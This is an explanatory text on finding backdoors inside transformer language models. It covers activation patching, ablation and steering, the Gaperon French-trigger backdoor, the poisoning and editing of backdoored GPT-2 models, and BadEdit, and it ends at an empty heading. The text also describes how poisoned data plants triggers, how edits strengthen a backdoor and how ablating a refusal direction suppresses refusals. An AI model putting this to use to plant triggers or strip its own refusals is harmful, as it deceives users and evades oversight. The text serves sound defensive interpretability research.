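# Locating Backdoors Inside Transformer Language Models

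## Backdoors, transformer parts and activation patching

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or any sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which a model splits text. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior. This can happen during pretraining, when the model first learns from a very large body of text, or during fine-tuning, when developers adapt it to a narrower purpose. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

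The developers of Gaperon, a publicly released family of language models, planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining for research. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the trigger is a Latin phrase of three words, or nine tokens. When an English passage ends in this phrase, the model continues in French instead of English. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for studying this trigger instead of a harmful one. Training a model on harmful triggers can also spoil its behavior on other inputs, and a switch from English to French is far easier to measure than a shift towards harmful text.

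Backdoors are usually scored by attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior. For the French trigger, a researcher can count the triggered prompts that the model continues in French. When the planted behavior is an insult or insecure code, researchers differ on what counts as one, so success rates from two studies are not always comparable.

Since 2023, several studies have searched backdoored models for the parts that carry the backdoor. Candidates include the embeddings, the early MLP layers, the attention heads and a single direction in the activations. If one small part produces the backdoor behavior, a defender could remove it and leave the rest of the model alone. Removal is much harder if the backdoor depends on much of the network, or on parts that the model also needs for ordinary text.

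### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each input token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Gaperon-8B. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream's values form a grid, with one vector for each combination of token position and layer (Gaperon-8B has 32 layers).

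Each layer adds two terms. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP layer. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one: it gives each earlier position a weight, mixes the information it finds there in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. Gaperon-8B has 32 heads in every layer. The MLP layer, the feed-forward part, works on each token position separately. It can transform whatever has already arrived at a position but cannot fetch anything from another one. A trigger that spans nine tokens can therefore influence the next word only if attention heads bring information about it to the place where the model makes its prediction.

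That place is the last position, the only one with access to the whole input. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable. For the French trigger, the logit difference is a convenient summary. It is the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average logit of a set of typically English ones, so a positive value means the model leans towards French.

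A component is a part of the model, such as a head or an MLP layer, and a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behavior. Each component's output is a separate term in the sum above, so a researcher can replace one term, keep the others unchanged, and run the later layers on the new sum.

### Three runs and a ratio

An activation is any intermediate value that the model computes while it processes an input. Activation patching, also called causal tracing, replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. For the French trigger it goes like this:

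1. In the clean run, the model processes an English passage followed by the real trigger. The researcher saves its activations. The model leans towards French.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same passage with the trigger spoiled, for example with a different Latin phrase of the same length in its place. The model stays in English.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, except that at one chosen spot the researcher overwrites the activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there.

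The word "clean" is ambiguous here. In activation patching, the clean run is the one that shows the behavior under study, so for a backdoor it is the run with the trigger. Backdoor researchers mostly use "clean" for inputs without a trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. "Triggered" and "untriggered" are safer terms because they avoid this confusion.

Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch closes:

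$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4.0 − (−2.0) = 6.0. Patching raises the logit difference by 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0, so recovery is 3.0 / 6.0 = 50%.

This number differs from a success rate, since a patch with 50% recovery might flip most of the continuations. At that point the logit difference is 1.0, and the model already leans towards French. A patch can also raise the number by breaking the model, without carrying the French signal. If it ruins the output so badly that every token gets the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and recovery is 2.0 / 6.0, or 33%. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives this warning for the symmetric case, where the two runs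 score $-x$ and $x$ and a ruined output gets 50%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends also checking the individual logits, to see whether the French ones rose or the English ones merely fell.

They still prefer the logit difference to most alternatives. Components add to the logits, so a component's effect on the logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Success rates are even coarser, because if ten heads each supply a tenth of the push towards French, the whole effect is attributed to the head that happens to take the output over the threshold.

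The results of a patching experiment depend on the choice of corrupted input, because only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two inputs show up. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, replaced each real trigger with fake Latin phrases that matched it in length and in tokens per word. A head that only detects Latin text behaves much the same in both runs, so it doesn't show up in the results. If they had compared the trigger with no phrase at all, such a head might well have looked like part of the backdoor. Another option is to overwrite the trigger's embeddings with random noise, but Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs that noise disrupts more in the model than the information it is meant to remove.

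Every patch needs its own run, which limits how finely researchers can search. Testing each of Gaperon-8B's 1,024 heads at each of nine trigger positions takes 9,216 runs for a single prompt, so researchers usually start with the whole residual stream at one layer and position and then narrow the search. Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each activation, to estimate the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its estimates are good for head outputs but poor for whole residual-stream vectors.

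Activation patching was in use before it was applied to backdoors. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted a statistical method that separates a drug's direct effect on a patient from its effect through an intermediate, such as aspirin taken for a headache the drug causes. They treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediates. Keeping the prompt "The nurse said that" unchanged, they set a neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured how far the model moved from "she" to "he". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the method its three runs and the name causal tracing. They used it to look for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability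 in the Wild*, identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that the much smaller GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They also introduced path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its effect on everything else unchanged.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying an activation from a triggered run into an untriggered one tests sufficiency, or whether that activation alone brings out the French. Replacing an activation in a triggered run with its untriggered value tests necessity, or whether the French goes away without it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first operation denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

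Kulumba and colleagues measure necessity by what they call mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery. In the invented example, if removing an activation lowers the logit difference of a triggered run from 4.0 to 1.0, mitigation is 50%. If the logit difference fell to −3.0, below its untriggered level, mitigation would be about 117%, and French tokens would be weaker than without the trigger.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose head A carries the first word of the trigger to the last position, head B carries the rest, and a later MLP layer raises the French logits only when both have arrived. Copying A's triggered output into an untriggered run has no effect, because B's half is missing, but removing A's output from a triggered run stops the French, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If A and B instead each carry the complete signal and the MLP layer responds to either,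 copying A's output into an untriggered run produces French. Removing it from a triggered run changes nothing, because B still carries the signal, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Running only one of the tests would miss the heads in one of these two models.

Redundancy of this sort occurs in real networks. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the Name Mover Heads copy the right name into the output. When the researchers knocked out all three of them, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. The researchers named eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but Nanda reports anecdotal signs that models trained without it also have redundancy, though weaker. A small effect from removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

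Sufficiency has a different weakness, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output repairs the prediction, but restoring only the head's output does not, since the corrupted run still lacks "Peace". An experimenter who only restores activations would therefore overlook the head. In a backdoored model, the experimenter could similarly mistake the place where the trigger takes effect for the place where the model recognizes it.

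### What goes in place of a removed activation

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to test whether the behavior depends on it. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They suspected this was because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and zero is an arbitrary value for those parts. If a head's output stays around 10 and the interesting variation is between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 removes the variation but also moves the output far outside its usual range.

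Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because their test sentences all repeat a name and averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Similarly, if a backdoor researcher averages a head's output over triggered prompts only, the trigger's signal survives the ablation because it is present in all of them. To remove the signal, the researcher has to average over untriggered prompts. Averaging over triggered prompts is useful for inserting the signal. Lasnier and colleagues patched each head's mean output across triggered inputs into the untriggered runs, which keeps what the head encodes consistently and weakens what is specific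 to one passage.

Resampling, or resample ablation, takes the replacement value from a run on another input, as in the necessity test described above. The model therefore receives a value it does produce, and if the other input differs only in the trigger, other information, such as the text's language and topic, stays in place. The results still depend on the corrupted input, and the two inputs must line up token by token. Zero and mean ablation don't require this alignment.

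A drop in French after an ablation may only mean that the model is worse at everything, whatever replaces the ablated activations, so careful studies include controls. Lasnier and colleagues compared removing their top-ranked heads with removing the same number of random heads.

### Four meanings of "localized"

Researchers who report that they have localized a backdoor may mean any of four things, and all four would be useful to know.

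Patching may identify a token position or a layer. If restoring the whole residual stream at the last token brings back the French, that position contains everything the later layers need. If restoring the last position does nothing after layer 2 but recovers almost everything after layer 8, attention heads in layers 3 to 8 must have moved the trigger's information there. Full recovery is guaranteed when all the trigger tokens are restored before the first layer, because the inputs differ nowhere else, and when the last position is restored after the last layer, because the model computes its logits from that vector. The informative results are those in between, which show the route the trigger's information takes.

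A claim about a component is narrower, because it concerns a particular head or MLP layer whose output shifts the result by itself. A claim about a subspace concerns combinations of the 4,096 dimensions in the vector at one spot in the grid. Only a few of these combinations may carry the signal, and in the limiting case just one.

None of these establishes the others. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal passes through a single position, but the work of bringing it there is spread across attention heads, none of which accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads make up only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position, but they are in several layers and at several tokens. An effect can also depend on a group of layers rather than a single one. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL in blocks of three, five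 and ten and got peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, while single layers alone showed only a weak peak. Several layers may have jointly produced an effect that none produces alone.

Restoring a complete activation vector shows that the backdoor signal is somewhere among its 4,096 numbers, but not how many dimensions it takes up. A researcher can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate triggered from untriggered activations, and may find a direction along which the two differ cleanly. Vig and colleagues point out that probes show only a correlation, since a representation can contain information that the model never uses. To show that a subspace carries the backdoor, a researcher has to change only the part of the activation inside it and check whether the output changes.

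Every patching result is limited to the prompts that produced it. A head that transmits the trigger in a thousand English web passages may serve an unrelated function in source code, so deleting it could impair the model's performance on code.

### Directions, steering and directional ablation

A direction is a unit vector $\hat v$ in activation space along which a feature may be encoded. The dot product $h \cdot \hat v$ measures how much of the feature an activation $h$ contains. A common way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation over inputs that have the feature minus the average over inputs that lack it. Dividing this difference by its length gives $\hat v$.

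Steering adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts. Directional ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

In a two-dimensional residual stream, the activation $h = (5, 0)$ and the direction $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so $h$ contains 3 units of the feature. Steering along $\hat v$ with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6), which contains 5 units. Directional ablation gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which contains none, and leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $\hat v$ unchanged. Steering with $\alpha = -3$ would give the same result for this activation but not for others, because steering shifts every activation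 by the same amount, while ablation removes however much of the feature each one contains. For example, (0, 5) contains 4 units, so steering with $\alpha = -3$ leaves 1 unit and ablation leaves none.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both operations on refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. They added the difference-in-means vector at a single layer, at all token positions, but ablated the direction at every layer and position so that no later layer could write it back. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding the vector caused refusals of harmless questions, and subtracting or ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful ones.

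Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a backdoor's behavior, and directional ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for it. If adding a "French" vector to an untriggered run makes the model write French, the vector can produce French, but the trigger may still work through something else, since a model that knows the language will have more than one way to produce it. If ablating the direction leaves the backdoor intact, either the direction was the wrong one or the signal takes up more than one dimension.

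An ablation that appears to remove a backdoor needs checking too, because it may have broken the model instead. Erasing a direction removes the activation's component along it, but may leave the activation at a point the model never reaches on real text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, that produced nonsense after such an ablation. A backdoored model in that state would also stop showing its planted behavior, so its attack success rate would drop to zero.

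## 2023: Early MLP layers and trigger embeddings in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made what they describe as the first attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor in a language model. They poisoned two versions of GPT-2 to produce toxic text in response to a trigger, and traced the backdoor to the early MLP layers, together with the embeddings of the trigger words. They also recovered part of the backdoor after replacing some of these MLP layers with very small matrices, an early hint that a few directions might be enough to capture a backdoor.

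The 2023 study is still useful because it applied four localization methods to the same backdoor, and the results don't all agree. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and studies from September 2025 onwards emphasize attention heads more.

### Two models and a weak backdoor

The smaller of the two models, which Lamparth and Reuel call a toy model, has 338,000 parameters in three layers, with four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They trained it from scratch on strings of words without grammar. Each word has a sentiment and is followed by words of the same sentiment, as in "happy good luck cheer" or "hate rage fail blame". One version of the model knows positive and negative words, and another also knows neutral words, with 250 words for each sentiment. The researchers then changed 3% of the strings so that negative words follow one particular positive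 word, such as "love".

The larger model is GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. The researchers fine-tuned it on paragraphs from books, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger phrase near the beginning and a highly toxic sentence later on.

For GPT-2 Medium, a separate classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The attack success rate is the average of these probabilities over the triggered prompts. It was 0.29, which could mean that 29 continuations in 100 were plainly toxic and the others harmless, or that the classifier gave every continuation a probability of about 0.29. The average for prompts without the trigger was 0.03, so the effect to be localized was a difference of 0.26.

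Each word in the toy models has a known sentiment, so no classifier is needed. Top-k negativity is the share of the ten highest logits that belong to negative words, averaged over 50 two-word inputs. A positive word followed by the trigger scored 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model, compared with 1.00 when an ordinary negative word replaced the trigger. Even in models built for the purpose, the trigger shifted the output towards negative words much less than an ordinary negative word did.

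### Four methods on the toy model

Lamparth and Reuel first examined the residual stream after layer 1 at the second word of each input. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the 64-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Inputs of each sentiment formed a cluster. Inputs ending in the trigger formed a separate group, even though the trigger is a positive word, and this group was absent in the model without a backdoor. They took this as a sign that poisoning had changed the trigger's embedding. The plot alone isn't enough to show this, because the first layer had already transformed the embedding.

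They went on to test the modules themselves, a module being the whole attention part or the whole MLP of one layer. Three of their methods work on the finished model:

- For mean ablation they took the averages over inputs without the trigger, both positive and negative.
- With the logit lens they multiplied a module's output by the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to turn a vector into logits. This gives the words that the output favors directly, before any later layer works on it.
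- For causal patching they ran the necessity test, with a module's average output on inputs of two positive words as the replacement.

The table gives the three-sentiment model's top-k negativity on inputs of a positive word and the trigger. The logit-lens column is for the module's own output at the trigger's position. Ranges cover the four heads of a layer.

| Module | Mean ablation | Logit lens | Causal patching |
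|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.00 | 0.12–0.54 | 0.00 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 attention | 0.50 | 0.02–0.40 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Unchanged model | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Mean ablation of any MLP removes all negativity, while ablating the attention of layer 2 or 3 raises it. Ablating the attention of layer 1 also removes all negativity, but the model then no longer produces coherent strings. The two-sentiment model fits this pattern less well, because ablating its layer 3 attention cuts negativity from 0.35 to 0.08, a large drop for a module expected to have little effect.

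The logit lens narrows the candidates to the MLPs of layers 1 and 3. Of the ten words that each MLP promotes most, all ten are negative for layer 1 and 7.5 are negative for layer 3. The layer 2 MLP promotes only positive words, yet replacing its output with an average removes the backdoor. Layer 3 may depend on that output, which the logit lens can't detect because it only measures a module's direct effect on the model's output. Or the replacement may simply disrupt the model.

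Causal patching was inconclusive. Patching any module reduced the negativity score to between 0.00 and 0.03, so every module looks necessary, even the layer 2 attention, whose mean ablation had raised the score. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the inserted activations disrupt the model too much. The score may also be part of the problem, because only about two of the top ten words were negative to begin with, and a small push towards positive words is enough to bring it to zero.

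The fourth method was to freeze some weights at their old values while training the rest of the model on the poisoned data. With all the MLPs frozen, the toy model still learned a weak backdoor, but it took 50% longer to train and reached 60% less negativity. The strongest backdoors came from runs that trained the MLPs, especially those that trained only the embeddings and the first MLP.

These results support the claim about MLPs in the toy model, but the test inputs favor that outcome. Each input has two words, with the trigger second, so the trigger is already at the position where the model predicts the next word. No attention head has to move information about it from an earlier position, so the toy model could hardly have shown whether heads matter when the trigger appears earlier in the text.

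### GPT-2 Medium

For the larger model, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. The table gives the resulting attack success rate, again measured as an average toxicity probability. Ablating single modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect.

| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
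| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| None (unchanged) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

We can learn little about the backdoor from the values for layer 1, because ablating either of its modules breaks the model's language. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP of GPT-2 models has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so they exclude it from their work on factual recall.

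Outside layer 1, ablating the MLP of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowers the rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the MLP of layer 5 has no effect. "Early MLP layers" is therefore a fair summary of where the effects are, although the layers aren't all consecutive and no single MLP accounts for the whole effect.

Ablating MLPs 2 and 3 together gave 0.12, barely less than the 0.13 from ablating MLP 3 alone. If their contributions were separate, ablating both would have removed the full 0.29, with 0.13 from MLP 2 and 0.16 from MLP 3. Their contributions therefore overlap, perhaps because MLP 3 uses MLP 2's output, and some of the backdoor effect remains without either layer.

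Outside layer 1, removing a layer's attention causes a drop of at most 0.06 in this table. Attention heads must still carry the trigger's signal, because the trigger phrase is in the middle of the prompt. If heads in several layers share that job, removing one layer's attention at a time may not reveal their role, as with the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The study did not ablate groups of heads across layers in GPT-2 Medium.

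### Replacing an MLP with a small matrix

Lamparth and Reuel also wanted to put a module's contribution back in a simpler form, to check that they had found the right place. Their tool for this is principal component projection ablation, or PCP ablation, which swaps a module for a matrix built from the main directions of the module's own output. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and collect the module's output vectors. The researchers used their test inputs, with and without the trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could do the same with any data that contains it.
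2. Subtract the average from these vectors and find their principal components. Each is a unit vector $a_i$, and they are perpendicular to one another.
3. Keep the first few, say $r$ of them, and replace the module with

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i,$$

   where $h$ is the vector that enters the module and each $\sigma_i$ is a scaling factor.
4. Let an automatic search choose the scaling factors so that the edited model's negativity scores come as close as possible to a target, such as those of the unedited model.

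The formula amounts to multiplying $h$ by a matrix of rank $r$, so its output can vary in only $r$ dimensions. An MLP in GPT-2 Medium has more than eight million weights, while a rank-2 replacement has two directions and two scaling factors. Once the directions are known, only the scaling factors can be adjusted.

In a small example, a module has two-dimensional vectors, the replacement has rank 1, and the module's outputs on three inputs are (1, 2), (4, 6) and (−2, −2). Their average is (1, 2), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, −4). These points all lie on one line, so the first principal component is the unit vector along it, $a = (0.6, 0.8)$.

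Now let the vector $h = (4, 2)$ enter the replaced module, with $\sigma = 2$. The dot product is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, so $h$ contains 4 units of the direction. The replacement returns 2 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4). This is added to the residual stream, as any module's output would be, and gives (8.8, 8.4), which contains 12 units. The vector (4, −3) contains 0 units, so the replacement returns nothing and the vector goes through unchanged. (GPT-2 rescales vectors before they enter a module, which the example leaves out.)

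The replacement's effect depends on the scaling factor $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, it triples the stream's component along the direction. With $\sigma = -1$, it returns (−2.4, −3.2), and the stream becomes (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along the direction, the same result as directional ablation. A value below −1 would reverse the component's sign.

The replacement is a limited model of an MLP because it measures its input and produces its output along the same direction, $a$. A real MLP could detect a trigger along one direction and write toxicity along a different one, but a PCP matrix can only strengthen or weaken the component already present along $a$. It can reproduce a backdoor only if the triggered state already has a component in the right direction when it reaches the replacement. Lamparth and Reuel assume that it does, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings of the trigger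 words. Their low-rank model of the MLPs and their claim about the embeddings therefore depend on each other.

### What the edits did

The replacements worked well in the toy models. Rank 1 was enough for the two-sentiment model. Whether the first MLP, the third MLP or both were replaced, triggered inputs scored 0.35, the same as in the unedited model, and scores for other inputs changed by at most 0.04. For the three-sentiment model, rank-2 replacements gave a score of 0.23 or 0.24 for a positive word followed by the trigger, compared with 0.23 before replacement.

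The search tuned the scaling factors to match these scores, so the agreement on triggered inputs is partly a result of the fitting. The rank-1 result is more informative, because a single scaling factor could fit all five kinds of input at once. Replacing the third MLP left the validation loss, which measures prediction error on held-out text, at 5.46. Replacing the first raised it to 6.25. An untrained model has a loss of 7.97, so replacing the first MLP undid nearly a third of the improvement from training.

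Raising the scaling factor of the first MLP's replacement strengthened the backdoor, and lowering it weakened the backdoor. In the two-sentiment model, the backdoor vanished at 60% of the factor's fitted value, while the triggered score was 0.20 at 80% and 0.42 at 110%. Scores for inputs without the trigger did not change.

The three-sentiment model allowed a more drastic edit, in which the researchers reversed the sign of one factor and halved the other. The score for a neutral word followed by the trigger rose from 0.38 to 0.68, while the score for two negative words fell from 1.00 to 0.08. The model now produced negative words almost only after the trigger, which the researchers present as tying negativity fully to the backdoor. The result also suggests that the two directions are not specific to the backdoor, since changing their strengths destroyed the model's usual tendency to follow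 negative words with negative words. A defender trying to remove only the backdoor would find it mixed up with general sentiment.

As a control, they replaced the attention of layer 2 with a rank-4 matrix and varied its scaling factors. The triggered score stayed between 0.26 and 0.30, compared with 0.23 in the unedited model, so inserting a tunable matrix does not produce the effect in every location.

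The same procedure was much less successful in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers simultaneously replaced MLPs 2 and 3 with rank-2 matrices, choosing one set of scaling factors to restore the backdoor and another to weaken it further. They also tried the replacement in an unpoisoned copy of the model, with and without altered embeddings for the trigger phrase.

| Model and edit to MLPs 2 and 3 | With trigger | Without trigger | Validation loss |
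|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no edit | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Poisoned, mean ablation | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Poisoned, rank 2, strengthened | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| Poisoned, rank 2, weakened | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Unpoisoned, no edit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.35 |
| Unpoisoned, rank 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.44 |
| Unpoisoned, rank 2 and altered embeddings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3.44 |

Mean ablation had lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.17, and the strengthened replacement restored 0.07 of that, about 40%. Lamparth and Reuel say it "only corrects the ASR tendency". They tried at most two MLPs because the linear replacement couldn't recover more than that.

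The weakened version, with a score of 0.07, is more interesting for a defender. It lowers the score more than deleting the two MLPs' contribution does, with the same increase in validation loss. However, a matrix that subtracts along a toxicity direction would lower the score whether or not the trained MLPs had used that direction for the backdoor, because it suppresses toxic text from any source. The untriggered score can't show whether this general suppression occurred, since it was already close to zero.

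In the unpoisoned model, the replacement brought the triggered score to 0.03, and also altering the embeddings doubled it to 0.06. This increase fits the reading above, in which the matrix needs a triggered state that already leans towards toxicity. But 0.06 is only a fifth of the score from poisoned training, so the components that Lamparth and Reuel identified reproduce only a small part of the mechanism. The crude linear replacement and the components they left out may each explain part of the shortfall.

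### Freezing layers while the backdoor forms

Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on the same poisoned data several times, each time freezing a different part of the model at its pretrained weights. If the backdoor is located in MLPs 2 and 3, freezing those layers should hinder it, and freezing a late layer should not.

Freezing MLP 2 lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to 0.14. Freezing MLP 13 also gave 0.14, and freezing MLP 16 or MLP 22 gave 0.12. Freezing the embeddings together with MLPs 2 and 3 gave the lowest rate, 0.10. The validation loss stayed at 3.24 or 3.25 in all these runs, so the model learned the ordinary part of its training data just as well.

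Freezing a single MLP more than halves the rate without increasing the loss, so it looks like a defense with little downside. But the results are hard to square with the earlier evidence about location. Mean ablation had found that layers 9 to 24 have no significant effect in the finished model, yet freezing MLP 16 or 22 helps slightly more than freezing MLP 2. The researchers argue that a different localization should be expected because freezing changes what training can do.

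That is plausible, because ablation tests which layers one finished model uses, while freezing tests which layers training can do without. But it doesn't fully explain the freezing results. If training could have put the backdoor into any MLPs that were free to change, freezing one of 24 should have weakened it very little. If the backdoor naturally formed in layers 2 and 3, freezing layer 22 should not have weakened it at all.

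There are two other possible explanations. The backdoor may depend on small changes to many layers at once, so that freezing any of them weakens it when training lasts only three passes over the data. Or success rates may vary a lot from one poisoned run to the next. The tables give only one value per condition, with no measure of variation between runs, so if the unfrozen model's 0.29 was unusually high, every frozen model would look like an improvement. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that this backdoor has to form in the early MLPs. The table also has no row for freezing the embeddings alone, so their share of the 0.10 is unknown.

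### Tracing a fact and editing it

Similar doubts had arisen about work on factual recall. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to find that the middle MLP layers matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Based on this finding, they built ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to the weights of one MLP. Unlike a PCP replacement, this matrix can read the fact's subject along one direction and write the new answer along another. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME by default edits layer 6, where causal tracing finds strong effects on average.

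Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country where a particular university is. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's embeddings and measured how far restoring a group of five neighboring MLP layers brought back the right answer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

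Tracing did not identify the best layers to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but ROME still changed those facts.

Hase and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But the pattern held for methods with less uniform results. Across several kinds of edit and editing method, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

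One of those kinds of edit, fact erasure, is close to what a defender wants to do with a backdoor, because it aims to make the right answer less probable without putting another in its place. Here too tracing added almost nothing, although knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it. The only clear link came from a task that nobody would need in practice, in which the researchers added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. In that task, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance in edit success.

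The proposed explanation is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Causal tracing shows where the information is during a run, while editing depends on where an intervention can change it. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which had shown that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better when it edits there.

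Later work qualifies the finding but doesn't overturn it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in two models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best layers to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, editing worked over a much broader range of layers and the correlation was 0.33. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the traced layer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower's location, it was layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the model had to complete. The method of corrupting the input also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in GPT-2 XL's middle layers was two to five times as high when they added noise to the subject's embeddings as when they substituted another subject.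 Hase and colleagues used noise, as Meng and colleagues had, but got similar results in a check that zeroed representations instead.

These studies edited facts learned in ordinary pretraining, which may differ from a backdoor planted in a few thousand fine-tuning steps. The one close parallel for backdoors is *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which wrote backdoors directly into the MLP weights of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Up to 100% of triggered inputs then produced the attacker's chosen output. In GPT-2 XL, the rate was close to 100% for edits in layers 15 to 35 and clearly lower for edits in the first ten or last five layers.

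### Does a low-rank replacement imply a low-rank backdoor?

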